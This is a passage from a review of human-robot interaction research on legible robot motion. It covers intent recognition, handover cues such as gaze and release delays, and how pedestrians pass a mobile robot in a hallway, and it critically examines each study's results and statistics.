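Chang and colleagues also measured how much of the time both partners were moving. The share was lowest when the robot moved predictably and did not recognize the person's intent. It was highest when the robot had only one of the two abilities, legible motion or intent recognition, so the program that got the most votes did not produce the most concurrent motion. The researchers suggest that people match a consistent pace. A robot that waits and then takes an indirect path is slow throughout, while one that starts early and goes straight to the bin is fast throughout. The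 researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it needs to be tested separately. They write that a robot with both abilities improves overall team performance, but their evidence for that comes mostly from ratings and votes.

### Rewarding the robot for a quick finish

The most direct evidence of faster completion comes from robots that learned their motion by working with people. In *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (Stulp, Grizou and colleagues, 2015), the robot varied its motion and gradually shifted towards the variations that let it and its human partner complete the task quickly and without mistakes. It had no model of the observer or formula for legibility. In two experiments, people became better at predicting the robot's intentions early, and the pairs completed the task faster and more reliably.

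Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) continued this work in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, with 30 people and a humanoid robot. The robot reached for a button, and the person pressed a button of the same color as soon as they felt confident which one the robot was reaching for. The robot was rewarded for finishing quickly, which indirectly rewarded it for being understood early. It learned to move legibly without anyone specifying what legible motion should look like.

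The task helps explain why inferring the robot's goal sooner also shortened the whole job. The person only has to press once, which takes almost no time and leaves no chance to look back at the robot halfway through. Almost all the time saved in inferring the goal is therefore saved in completing the person's part. When the person has to gather ingredients, that time can be lost much more easily.

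When the same person and robot repeat a task many times, the pair may improve because the person gets used to the robot, even if its motion is no easier to read. But Busch and colleagues found that motion the robot had optimized with one person was also more legible to people who had not been through the same training, so the motion itself must have become easier to read.

It is harder to tell how much of the faster completion came from a clearer path, because a reward for speed also favors any other change that shortens the job, such as moving faster. Busch and colleagues also found that the way the learning algorithm represented the learned motion affected how well it worked for people in general, so rewarding speed doesn't guarantee a motion that everyone can read.

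Some newer work looks for benefits other than speed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested whether legible help made the collaboration feel better and reduced control effort while keeping the task as efficient. In the study, 15 people used a game controller to steer a real robot arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. The robot inferred which box they wanted and helped them reach it, either in the standard way or with motion that showed what it had inferred. The arm moved at no more than 5 cm per second, so crossing its 60-cm workspace would take at least 12 seconds, which leaves a person plenty of time to use a cue.

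In a simulated version, the researchers also stopped participants midway to ask what they understood. They didn't do this with the real arm because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and raised safety risks. With the real arm, they could therefore measure effort and experience, but couldn't directly measure when people understood the robot.

### When a direct path does as well

In one live experiment, legible motion had no significant advantage, even in how soon people understood the robot. Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *“Me and You Together” Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks*, had a Baxter robot pour water for 33 participants in groups of three. Each person had to work out whether the robot was coming to their cup, and then either go along with the movement or move the cup slightly away.

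Every group tried predictable motion, legible motion and a hybrid that chose between the two for each cup. The median times before people understood the robot were:

| What the person had to realize | Predictable | Legible | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is serving me | 2.63 s | 3.00 s | 1.70 s |
| The robot is serving someone else | 2.66 s | 1.59 s | 1.11 s |

The hybrid was significantly faster than both alternatives in each row, while legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly in either. The null result in the second row is less clear than the paper suggests. The printed p-value for legible against predictable motion is 0.77, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.075, which would be close to the usual threshold, though not to the study's stricter threshold for multiple comparisons. A wide swing may help the people the arm steers away from more than the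 person it is heading for.

Six of the 33 predictable movements also led to confusion about whom the robot was serving, compared with one legible movement and no hybrid ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It may seem odd that the hybrid could beat both motions when it only chose between them. This makes sense if each motion works better in some layouts, because always using the same one means using it where it does badly. The hybrid took the direct path in these cases:

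- Other cups closely surrounded the target.
- Other cups stood on the side from which the arm would approach.
- Only one cup remained, or the target was already obvious.

The robot used a legible path when all the other cups were on one side, so that the arm could swing through the empty space on the other side. While designing these rules, Faria and colleagues found that legible movements confused people more than direct ones when the possible targets were less than 50 cm apart.

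The number of cups may explain why this seems to contradict the tea-order result, where legible motion helped because the cups were close together. Only two cups remained in that test, so the arm could swing outwards without approaching the other one. When three people are holding cups, a wide path around one cup may pass close to a neighbor's. This fits the observer model's result for the middle cup of three.

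The comparison has limits. The last person served in each round already knew it was their turn, whatever the robot did. The researchers also taught the robot both kinds of motion by guiding its arm by hand, so the legible paths may have been less effective than ones a planner would find. Participants hardly noticed the hybrid's advantage when they compared the programs. They rated it as more legible than the others, but when asked which program was least confusing, 13 chose legible motion, 11 the hybrid and 9 predictable motion.

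A direct path should also be enough when the person has nothing to infer. Dragan and colleagues suggest that even functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work where everyone knows their role and no one works close to the robot. They recommend predictable motion when people do work close by, since an unexpected swing could make someone uncomfortable.

The tea-order and pouring experiments also leave out the delay that a longer path can cause. In the pouring task, the legible version was slightly quicker, at 60.5 seconds against 62.0. If a legible path delays the robot, the direct path is better for someone who can't continue without the cup or already knows which cup is coming.

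## Which signals help people take an object from a robot?

People time their reach better when a robot clearly shows that it has stopped carrying an object and started offering it. In a handover, the object passes directly from one hand or gripper to another. The receiver usually knows that the robot is bringing them something, so they have less to infer than in the tea-order task, but they still have to judge when and where to reach. Reaching late keeps the robot waiting, while reaching early leaves the person tugging at an object that the robot won't release.

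*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes a handover as two processes. The giver and receiver move close enough to transfer the object, and they exchange the information that guides the transfer. Some of that information comes from context, since a mechanic who has just asked for a tool expects to be handed one. The rest comes from cues, as in the paper's example of a man handing out flyers, who holds them close to his body until someone approaches and then reaches out.

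### From approach to release

Researchers divide handovers into phases in slightly different ways, but four steps cover what the receiver needs to know:

| Step | What the robot does | What the receiver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Carries the object towards the person | Whether the object is for them |
| Offer | Moves the object to where they can take it | Whether the carrying is over, and where the object will stop |
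| Transfer | Holds the object while the person grasps it | When to take hold |
| Release | Opens its gripper | When the robot will let go, and what makes it do so |

The last step of a handover, when the giver lets go, is less obvious with a robot than with a person. Many robots let go only when they detect a pull or a drop in the weight they are holding. *Human Preferences for Robot Eye Gaze in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Faibish, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people new to robots expected the robot to watch the handover and not just rely on a force sensor. Someone with that expectation might hold the object gently and wait for the robot to see this and let go, while the robot waits for a pull.

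### Carrying and offering

In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) first recorded what happened when HERB, the two-armed robot from the video studies, handed out drinks at an all-day public demonstration. The robot picked up a bottle, turned towards the visitors, asked them to take the drink and waited for someone to pull on it. If nobody did within 10 seconds, it turned away and dropped the bottle in a bin.

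Visitors took the drink in only 29 of 147 attempts. They reached too early in 15 of these and needed a prompt from the demonstrator in 7, while the other 7 went smoothly. The robot gave up in 28 other attempts, and the demonstrator took the bottle in the remaining 90.

Some visitors were deep in conversation and may not have heard the robot. But even when they turned to look at it, they didn't realize it was offering them the bottle. Some people reached early because the robot's arm was already in its final position while the robot was turning, so no movement marked the change from carrying to offering.

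Cakmak and colleagues proposed two remedies. Spatial contrast means offering the object in a pose that looks different from anything else the robot does with an object. Temporal contrast means carrying the object in a pose that looks different from the offer, so that the movement between the two poses shows when to take it.

To find a distinctive handover pose, researchers asked 50 people to label 15 pictures of a robot holding a drink. The choices included carrying the drink, handing it over, looking at it and showing it to someone. The robot's arm was extended in all four poses that people mostly labeled as handing over.

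In the main experiment, 24 people sat at a computer while HERB drove up and offered them a bottle from the side. Half of them watched the robot approach, and the other half were busy with an attention test on the screen. Each person experienced all four combinations of spatial and temporal contrast twice. Without temporal contrast, the robot carried the bottle only 10 cm back from where it would hold it for the offer. The number of people who reached too early was:

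| Carrying pose | Offer with extended arm | Offer with arm less extended |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different from the offer | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly the same as the offer | 9 | 3 |

An extended arm was a strong signal, but it caused trouble when the robot drove with its arm already out. Six of the 12 people who were watching grabbed the bottle while the robot was still moving and held on until they got it. Three of the busy participants touched the bottle, gave up and went back to the test.

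Temporal contrast significantly shortened the time people spent holding the bottle before they could take it. It didn't significantly change how long the robot waited once it was ready, so people apparently reached later without delaying the handover. Early attempts could make the robot wait longer, because some people waited longer than necessary to try again after a failed attempt.

Spatial contrast didn't significantly change either waiting time. But as Cakmak and colleagues acknowledge, the participants knew that the robot would only bring them a drink, so they had no reason to wonder what the extended arm meant. The public demonstration is better evidence of whether people recognize an offer they aren't waiting for, though it didn't compare poses.

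The busy participants missed an average of 2.54 characters in the attention test when the robot used temporal contrast, compared with 3.05 when it didn't. This difference is small relative to the variation between people, and the paper gives no significance test for it. Such a benefit would still matter at work, where someone who reaches too early interrupts another job unnecessarily.

### Looking at the handover spot

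A robot with a head can also signal with its gaze. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) first watched 12 people hand each other bottles. In 68 percent of the 120 handovers, the giver looked at the spot where the bottle would change hands. In another 13 percent, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver's face.

The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot with a head that turns. In a third pattern, the robot kept its head down and looked towards the floor as it extended its arm. The researchers recruited 102 people at a university orientation event and analyzed data from 96. Each person took two bottles, with a different gaze pattern each time. People reached sooner the second time regardless of the gaze pattern, so the researchers compared only the first handovers, a between-subjects comparison with about 32 people per pattern.

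The arm stopped 2.02 seconds after it started to move. A sensor at the edge of the table recorded when the person's hand crossed it:

| Where the robot looked while offering the bottle | Average reach time | Compared with the arm stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the floor | 2.54 s | 0.52 s after |
| At the handover spot | 1.91 s | 0.11 s before |
| At the handover spot, then at the person's face | 2.26 s | 0.24 s after |

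People reached for the object 0.63 seconds sooner when the robot looked at the handover spot than when it looked at the floor (p < .005). This is a large effect, about as big as the typical variation between people. When the robot's gaze ended at the person's face, reach times did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions.

Moon and colleagues suggest that people could tell from the gaze where the bottle would stop, so they could start reaching there before the arm arrived. But in a follow-up by the same team, Faibish and colleagues reported that people reached even sooner when the robot looked continuously at their face, which gives no information about where the bottle will stop. This makes the first explanation less convincing. People may instead have taken the gaze as a sign that the robot was attending to them and ready to begin. The robot looking at the floor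 may also have made people hesitate, in which case some of the 0.63-second difference reflects a bad baseline rather than a helpful cue.

The follow-up also found that people thought the robot communicated timing better when it shifted its gaze from the handover spot to their face, or the reverse, than when it kept its gaze fixed. Yet these shifts didn't make them reach sooner. Moon and colleagues had wondered whether people paused to return the robot's look before they finished reaching.

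In *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, Zheng, Moon and colleagues (2014) analyzed videos of 97 people frame by frame. They confirmed that the robot's gaze affected when people reached, and found that it also affected where people looked, which explained some of the unexpected results of the first study. But the same team did both studies with almost the same number of people (96 in the first), and the videos may come from the same sessions, so the second study shouldn't count as an independent replication.

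The robot's gaze affected people's opinions less than their reaching. In the first study, people showed no significant preference among the three gaze patterns, nor did they find any of them significantly more natural or better at signaling the handover's timing. Participants tended to favor whichever handover came second, which made differences harder to detect. Twelve people mentioned the head movement or eye contact approvingly, and another twelve said they noticed no difference between the two handovers.

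Moon and colleagues warn that their results may apply only to people new to the robot, who probably watched it more closely than a regular user would. Some participants didn't look at the robot's head at all. In repetitive handovers, people may not need gaze cues even from each other.

A robot can also help by looking at the person's face before a handover starts. Faibish and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which a robot fetched parts that a person asked for. When the robot looked at their face rather than at its own arm, people engaged with it sooner, smiled more often, and felt more responsible for the task.

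### Does the shape of the reach matter?

If legible motion helps people guess which cup a robot will fetch, a well-chosen path might also help them take an object from its hand. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) tested four paths based on models of how people move. One went straight to the handover spot, another followed an ellipse, and the other two curved in different planes. Each of the 32 participants completed 12 handovers, taking a water bottle, a vitamin bottle and a cube once with each path.

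The paths made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Average reach times ranged from 4.15 to 4.28 seconds (p = .66), and the robot began to let go after 5.84 to 5.95 seconds on average (p = .93). Ratings of fluency, trust, safety, predictability and naturalness did not differ significantly either, and many participants said they couldn't tell the paths apart.

The reach times suggest why. The robot took four seconds to extend its arm because its joints couldn't move any faster along these paths, and on average people started to reach only after the arm had stopped. By then they could see exactly where the object was, so a path that revealed the location earlier would not have helped them. A handover between people takes about 1.2 seconds, according to Calvert and colleagues, and the path may matter more at that speed.

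People also had little to infer in this task, because the robot served only one person and the handover spot varied by no more than 3 cm in each direction. In the observer model, such a scene has a single goal, so a legible path adds no information about the goal.

Calvert and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-like motion led to quicker handovers. That work compared a smooth reach with a conventional robot speed profile, while Calvert and colleagues modeled all four of their paths on human movement. Their null result suggests that the choice between several reasonable paths matters little for a slow arm, but it doesn't show that people would respond equally well to jerky or erratic movement.

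### Holding on for a second longer

A robot can also use the moment of release as a signal. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014), Admoni, Dragan and colleagues wanted the robot HERB to show people where to put an object by turning its head. In early attempts, people watched the robot's hand so intently that they missed its head movements.

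In the experiment, 32 people took five colored blocks from HERB and sorted them into a yellow box and a blue box. They could sort the blocks however they liked, and they knew that the robot might make suggestions. As the person grasped each block, the robot turned its head towards one of the boxes. For half of the participants, the robot always let go as its head began to turn. For the others, it held on to the third and fifth blocks for one second longer, until its head faced the box.

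The fifth block was the main test because it was 70 percent one color and HERB looked at the box of the other color, so following the cue seemed wrong. With the delay, 63 percent of people followed the cue, compared with 19 percent without it. The delay also raised the share of people who noticed that the robot was making suggestions from 38 to 75 percent. People looked at the robot's head for an average of 50.6 seconds with the delay and 24.7 seconds without it, in an interaction that lasted about two minutes and 20 seconds.

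The third block was half yellow and half blue, so the suggestion was easier to accept. With the delay, 75 percent of participants followed it. The paper reports a rate of 56 percent without the delay, but its overall rate of 59 percent implies 44 percent. Either way, the effect fell just short of significance (p = .057).

Admoni and colleagues argue that the delay both drew attention to the cue and made people more willing to follow it, but the evidence for the first effect is much stronger. Among people who noticed the suggestions, 10 of 12 (83 percent) followed the one for the fifth block with the delay, compared with 2 of 6 (33 percent) without it. These groups are small, and the people who noticed the cue unaided may have differed from those who noticed it because of the delay. Without the delay, some may also have only glimpsed the head turning and been less sure what it meant.

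Eye contact before the suggestion made no significant difference. In one version, HERB looked at the person's face before turning to the box, and in the other its head moved just as much but never faced the person. HERB's face is little more than a pair of cameras on a platform, and with only eight people in each combination of gaze and delay, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The delay made the handover less smooth. Admoni and colleagues report that a handover between two people takes about half a second from the receiver's first touch to the giver's release, so an extra second is noticeable. A few participants never looked up and concentrated on pulling the block out of the robot's hand. Participants also rated the robot and the teamwork, but the paper doesn't compare these ratings with and without the delay, so it isn't clear how much the delay bothered them.

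The experiment also shows that a signal can influence people without helping them. HERB's suggestion for the fifth block was deliberately counterintuitive, and following it didn't improve the sorting. The delay would be useful if the robot had information the person lacked, such as which box was already full.

### When the person hands something to the robot

When a person gives an object to a robot, they need to know when the robot is ready to take it and when it has a firm hold. To study where the robot should look, Faibish and colleagues showed 72 students videos of a robot taking objects from an actor, and had another 72 hand objects to it themselves. Both groups preferred the robot to look at the giver's face, then at the hand during the transfer, then back at the face. They also thought this pattern communicated timing best (p < .0001). The researchers found no evidence that the preference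 depended on the object's size or fragility, or on whether the giver sat or stood. However, they told the video viewers to watch the robot's eyes closely, so the video results can't show whether people would notice the gaze unprompted.

Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, asked how soon a robot should start to move when handed an object. At a chime, the person picked up a bottle and held it out, and the robot recognized the handover from their movements. The researchers tested five settings, with the arm's average start time ranging from 2.4 to 6.0 seconds after the chime. Twenty people completed 40 handovers each and rated the timing on a scale from too early to too late.

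A line fitted to the ratings put the ideal start at 3.38 seconds after the chime. That includes the time the person needs to react, pick up the bottle and bring it forward, so it doesn't mean that a robot should wait three seconds once someone holds out an object. For the same reason, it isn't directly comparable to the much shorter 429 to 626 milliseconds that, according to Leusmann and colleagues, people preferred when they took an object from a robot.

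The estimate is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The fitted line explained 28 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the analysis treated 200 ratings from 20 people as independent. Timing had no significant effect on ratings of fluency (p = .36). It did affect ratings of competence and trust overall, but no two settings differed significantly on either. People can evidently tell when a robot moves too late, but small deviations from the ideal seem to do little harm.

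Leusmann and colleagues also had to add a sound when the gripper closed, because participants were confused about when the robot would take hold of the bottle. This is the counterpart of the release problem, since a person who lets go too soon will drop the object.

### Is it better to reach earlier?

The two main experiments seem to favor opposite behavior. Looking at the handover spot made people reach earlier, and researchers counted that as an improvement. Temporal contrast stopped people from reaching early, and researchers counted that as an improvement too. The results are compatible once the robot's readiness is taken into account:

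```
person gets the object = later of (hand arrives, robot is ready) + time to let go
person's wait          = how long the hand is there before the robot is ready
robot's wait           = how long the robot is ready before the hand arrives
```

If a hand needs 0.5 seconds beyond the reach times to get from the table edge to the bottle, it arrives after 2.41 seconds when the robot looks at the handover spot and after 3.04 seconds when the robot looks at the floor. If the robot is ready when its arm stops, at 2.02 seconds, the person can take the bottle 0.63 seconds sooner by reaching earlier.

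Now suppose that the robot can't release the bottle until 3.0 seconds have passed. The earlier reach then saves only 0.04 seconds, and the person spends 0.59 seconds holding a bottle that won't come loose. (The 0.5 and 3.0 seconds are invented.)

In the gaze experiment, the arm had usually stopped before anyone could have grasped the bottle, and all the handovers succeeded. Even so, Calvert and colleagues report that the gaze patterns made no difference to when the robot released the bottle, although people reached for it at different times. The formula would predict an earlier release. Perhaps people who reached early slowed down near the gripper or took longer to grip the bottle. As in the tea-order task, people gained time early on, but there is no good evidence that they finished sooner.

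An average also doesn't show how many people reach much too soon. If reach times followed a bell curve, about one in six people would have crossed the table edge more than 0.6 seconds before the arm stopped. Reaching early did no harm with this robot, but Moon and colleagues point out that many robots control their release on the assumption that the gripper is already in place when the person takes hold. Someone who grabs the object before then may pull hard and damage or drop it.

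One solution is to make the robot ready sooner. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* (Medina, Duvallet and colleagues, 2016) presents a controller that treats reaching, passing and withdrawing as one continuous movement. In the paper's tests, it produced lower forces between person and robot than a conventional controller that switches from one phase to the next. A cue that makes people reach early is much less risky if the robot can handle a hand arriving while its arm is still moving.

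Another solution is to match the timing of the cue to the gripper, so that a robot that releases slowly looks at the handover spot later. Moon and colleagues ask how much changing the timing of the robot's gaze would affect when people reach, but their experiment doesn't answer this because the robot always shifted its gaze as its arm began to extend.

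## Do people pass a mobile robot more smoothly when its path shows its intent?

Goyal and colleagues ran two laboratory studies of people walking towards a moving robot in a narrow hallway. People changed pace less when the robot's path showed early which side it would take. A path that showed only the robot's destination didn't help.

### Why the passing side matters

Two people who meet head-on in a hallway need to agree on which side to pass, but they don't need to know each other's destinations. If both step toward the same side of the hallway, they block each other and have to try again. People usually agree on a side through glances, the way they turn their bodies, and small changes of path. A robot without a face has to signal its side mainly through its path.

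Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper argued in *Social Momentum* (2018) that a robot among pedestrians should show how it intends to avoid them rather than where it is going. Their method, also called Social Momentum, uses people's recent movements to estimate how they expect to pass one another. The robot then moves in a way that reinforces those expectations.

A robot that drives straight along a corridor soon makes its destination obvious, but its path doesn't show on which side it will pass a person. In the observer model, two points 5 m ahead, one 50 cm to each side of the center line, can represent the two passing sides. With the same illustrative scale as in the two-cup example, each side keeps a probability of 50 percent if the robot drives down the middle. If it drifts 20 cm to the right over the first meter, the probability of the right side rises to 92 percent.

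### Five ways to steer the same robot

For their first study, Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long out of room dividers, with an easel at each end. They recruited 45 people from a university, with an average age of 22, and asked them to imagine inspecting a factory. Participants walked back and forth, placing a colored sticker on an easel after each crossing, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. A gong signaled when the robot was ready to set off, so they met it head-on every time. The robot drove at up to 0.33 m/s, about 30 percent of people's average walking speed.

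Each participant made six crossings with each of five controllers, the programs that steer the robot:

| Controller | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| No legibility | Headed for its end of the hallway and avoided collisions, without trying to show its intent |
| Destination | Also favored motion that made its end of the hallway obvious |
| Fixed side | Favored motion that showed a passing side, which the researchers assigned at random |
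| Adaptive side | Showed a passing side too, but chose the one the person seemed less likely to take |
| Social Momentum | Reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from both partners' movements |

All five controllers planned three seconds ahead and assumed that the person would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

The direct path already showed the destination, so the destination controller added no useful information. It may have made matters worse, because rewarding a robot for heading straight to its destination makes it less likely to move aside. Participants complained that the robot ignored where they were and took the path they were already on.

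### Earlier agreement and steadier walking

At each moment of an encounter, the researchers calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They considered the conflict resolved once this predicted distance, measured center to center, reached 0.8 m and no longer fell below it. Conflict-resolution time is the time from then until the two were closest, so a longer time means an earlier resolution.

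| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1–9) | Discomfort rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three passing-side controllers led to a significantly earlier resolution than the other two, and Social Momentum led to the earliest. With the robot at full speed and the person at average walking speed, 1.63 seconds corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 m, and 0.28 seconds to about 40 cm. With the destination controller, comfortable clearance typically appeared only when the robot and the person were almost side by side. It never appeared if they passed less than 0.8 m apart, so the lowest averages may reflect tight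 passes as well as late decisions.

People also sped up and slowed down less with each of the three passing-side controllers than with either of the other two, but their paths weren't significantly straighter. Smoother passing here means a steadier pace. The researchers don't report whether people crossed the hallway faster. Doing so would have gained participants little, because they had to wait at the easel for the next gong.

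### Did people read the path, or did the robot make room?

Goyal and colleagues interpret an earlier resolution to mean that the person recognized sooner which side the robot would pass on. The measure alone can't establish this, because the robot's own movement also changes the predicted distance.

Suppose a person walks at 1.1 m/s towards a robot 3.5 m away, and their paths are 20 cm apart. If both go straight, they will collide. If the robot turns 45 degrees away from the person's path at 0.33 m/s, the predicted minimum distance between them rises to 0.8 m. The conflict now counts as resolved, although the person hasn't reacted and may not have looked up.

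For Social Momentum, the connection is closer still. This controller rewards the robot for increasing the angular momentum of the pair, which describes how strongly the two are moving around each other. If both have a mass of one unit, the two quantities are:

```
angular momentum about the midpoint = ½ × |Δp × Δv|
predicted closest distance          = |Δp × Δv| / |Δv|
```

Δp is the robot's position relative to the person, Δv is its relative velocity, and × is the vector product. The second line holds while the two are approaching each other. Apart from the relative speed, the robot was maximizing the same quantity that determines when the conflict counts as resolved, so Social Momentum's lead on this measure is partly a result of what it maximizes.

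Still, the robot's swerve probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers estimated how much each partner's velocity changes reduced the conflict, and people did at least 77 percent of the avoiding on average with every controller. People also walked more steadily, which is separate evidence that the encounters became easier, although a robot that just gets out of the way could have the same effect.

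The researchers also tuned each controller separately, and Social Momentum swerved earliest and widest. Its lead over the other passing-side controllers may therefore come as much from the size of the swerve as from how it represents intent.

### People's ratings of the robot

Participants rated the robot as significantly more competent with Social Momentum or the adaptive controller than with any other controller. The fixed-side robot scored exactly the same as the robot with no legibility, even though people passed it more smoothly. Some participants acknowledged that it chose a path that avoided a collision, while others found it aimless or complained that it didn't adapt to how they walked.

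Showing early which side the robot would pass on was enough to make people move more smoothly, but they rated the robot more highly only when it also responded to them. Discomfort followed a similar but less clear pattern. The adaptive controller caused significantly less discomfort than the fixed-side and destination controllers, but the controller with no legibility didn't differ significantly from any of the others.

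Participants also rated their agreement that they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was headed. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the controllers. This was the study's only direct question about legibility, and legible motion had scored well on this kind of question in the tea-order experiment.

The question's wording may explain the null result. Taken literally, the question is about the robot's destination, which was obvious with all five controllers. A question about which side the robot would take might have produced a different answer. Still, the null result leaves only indirect evidence for earlier understanding. The researchers also turned to conflict-resolution time only after finding no differences on this question. The ranking held for comfort distances from 0.6 to 1.0 m, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.8 m, but a study that chose the measure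 in advance would be more convincing.

### Signaling a side and keeping to the customary side

People often have a habitual side for passing each other, and 69 percent of encounters ended on the same side. The adaptive robots may therefore have done well because they let people pass on the side they preferred, rather than because their paths were clear.

The fixed-side controller was partly designed to address this, since it signaled a side without regard to custom. With it, 51 percent of encounters ended on the customary side, compared with 76 percent with no legibility and 81 percent with the destination controller. Even so, conflicts ended about a second sooner with the fixed-side controller than with either the no-legibility or the destination controller. If following custom were what made encounters go smoothly, the fixed-side controller should have done worst.

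The 51 percent is also some of the best evidence that the robot's path influenced people's behavior. People mostly kept to their habitual side when left to themselves, but with the robot they gave up that side about as often as the random assignment required. Some may have read the robot's swerve as a signal, and others may just have walked through whichever half of the hallway was free. If the robot kept the same side throughout a trial, as the paper's description suggests, people could also have learned the robot's side on the first crossing and remembered it for the other five.

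The study design leaves unclear why people rated the fixed-side robot as less competent than the adaptive ones. They may have disliked having to pass on the unusual side, or disliked a robot that didn't respond to them. Comparing the fixed-side encounters that followed custom with those that broke it would help separate these explanations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive controllers don't separate clear signaling from accommodating the person, and suggest varying the two independently.

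Custom played a much larger role in an online study. For *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues showed 166 people four videos of a four-legged robot turning a corner into a hallway 1.5 m wide and meeting a pedestrian. In one video, the robot kept to the right, walked slowly and pointed its arm where it was about to go. Each of the other three videos left out one of these behaviors.

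Viewers ranked the complete version best and the robot that didn't keep right worst. Removing the pointing lowered the ranking about as much as raising the walking speed from 0.5 m/s to 1.3 m/s. Viewers even considered the slow robot in the middle of the hallway less safe than the fast one that kept right.

Keeping right is itself a way of showing intent, so this finding doesn't show that custom matters more than legibility. Ikeda and colleagues mention that other researchers had treated keeping right as a legibility signal, and they chose the arm gesture as a more explicit one. Viewers found the robot's intended path less clear when it didn't keep right. A robot in the middle of such a narrow hallway is also in the way, whatever it communicates. The study supports moving to the expected side where there is one, but it offers little guidance on what a robot should do when the person is already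 heading for that side.

### Showing that the robot has noticed

A robot's path can also show a person that the robot has seen them. For *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (2006), Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt had 10 people each walk past a robot six times in a real corridor 2.5 m wide. The robot drove at 0.6 m/s and began to move to its right when the person was 6 m away. It stayed there while they passed, then returned to its original path. The researchers chose this speed and the 6 m distance because people had preferred them in a pilot study, which the same researchers describe in *Human-robot embodied interaction in hallway settings* (2005).

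The main experiment compared three settings for how much room the robot tried to leave beside the person. The widest, 40 cm, had the highest average comfort rating, 4.25 out of 5. The researchers define intimate space as the area within 45 cm of the body, and they take this result as a sign that people want a robot to stay out of it. But all three settings were below 45 cm, so the ratings can't show whether that boundary matters. Only 10 people took part, and the researchers treat the results as indications that need confirming.

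In a study by Pacchierotti and colleagues, the robot swerved only as far as it needed to leave the required space, so it sometimes carried straight on if someone had already stepped well aside. People objected to this, and one said the robot "was not reacting to my presence but just going its way". They had enough room to pass, but the robot's movement gave no sign that it had detected them. The researchers conclude that a robot should always signal, even when the person has already left enough space.

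A swerve can also be too large. Fast walkers found the widest maneuver slow and unnecessary, and one felt that the robot was paying him too much attention. Participants with a technical background tended to walk faster and closer to the robot, and they slightly preferred the 0.3-m setting. Exaggerated reaching motions have a similar limit, although here people seem to have objected to the delay and the unnecessary movement rather than doubted what the robot was doing.

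The robot's rule of always moving right also caused trouble. Three people walked on the left side of the corridor, imagining that they had to reach an office there, and had to go back to the right when the robot moved to pass them. Unlike the adaptive controllers, Pacchierotti and colleagues' robot always signaled the same side, so it couldn't adjust to someone who had a good reason to walk on the left. Its consistency probably helped in other ways, though, since people rated all three settings as more comfortable in the second round of trials than in the first.

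### When the pedestrian is distracted

Many people in hallways are looking at a phone or listening to something. The observer model suggests that legible motion would help them less, but Goyal and colleagues predicted that it would help them more. They reasoned that attentive people can share the work of avoiding a collision, while distracted people depend more on clear signals from the robot.

The researchers recruited another 45 people for their second study, who did the same sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the robot under three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no legibility. For comparison, the researchers reused the results from the first study's undistracted participants.

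The distraction had an effect, but it wasn't severe. Average mental demand was 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 without distraction, and people walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11. Still, 91 percent answered the questions perfectly. The researchers say the robot's low speed probably let people concentrate on the questions without fear of a collision.

Measures of people's movement still favored legible motion. Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no legibility, and all the differences were significant. Average acceleration was lower with both legible controllers than with no legibility, but the difference was significant only for Social Momentum. Participants' ratings of the robot didn't differ significantly between the controllers.

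The researchers had predicted that distraction would change how much legible motion helped people, but they found no evidence of this on any measure. This is fairly weak evidence that distraction makes no difference, because detecting an interaction usually takes many more participants than detecting a simple difference between two controllers. The two groups also took part in separate studies, and the attentive group encountered five controllers while the distracted group encountered three.

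A direct comparison of the two groups also showed no difference in how the controllers affected ratings. The researchers suggest that people may need to pay attention to appreciate a legible robot, because only the attentive group rated the legible robots as significantly more competent. But a difference that is significant in only one group may still be about the same size in both.

Conflicts also ended earlier with distracted people than with attentive ones under all three controllers, which is odd if conflict-resolution time measures how early a person understands the robot. Slower walking explains only part of the difference, because the distance at which conflicts ended was also greater with distracted people. With the robot at full speed, that distance rose from about 2.3 m with attentive people to 3.0 m with distracted people under Social Momentum, and from about 0.4 to 1.0 m with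 no legibility.

Distracted people may have kept to one side as a precaution. The robot also did more of the avoiding, 20 percent compared with 14 percent without legibility. Either could have ended conflicts earlier without anyone reading the robot's intent better. The comparison between controllers within the distracted group still stands, but it is safer to describe the benefit as smoother passing than as quicker understanding.

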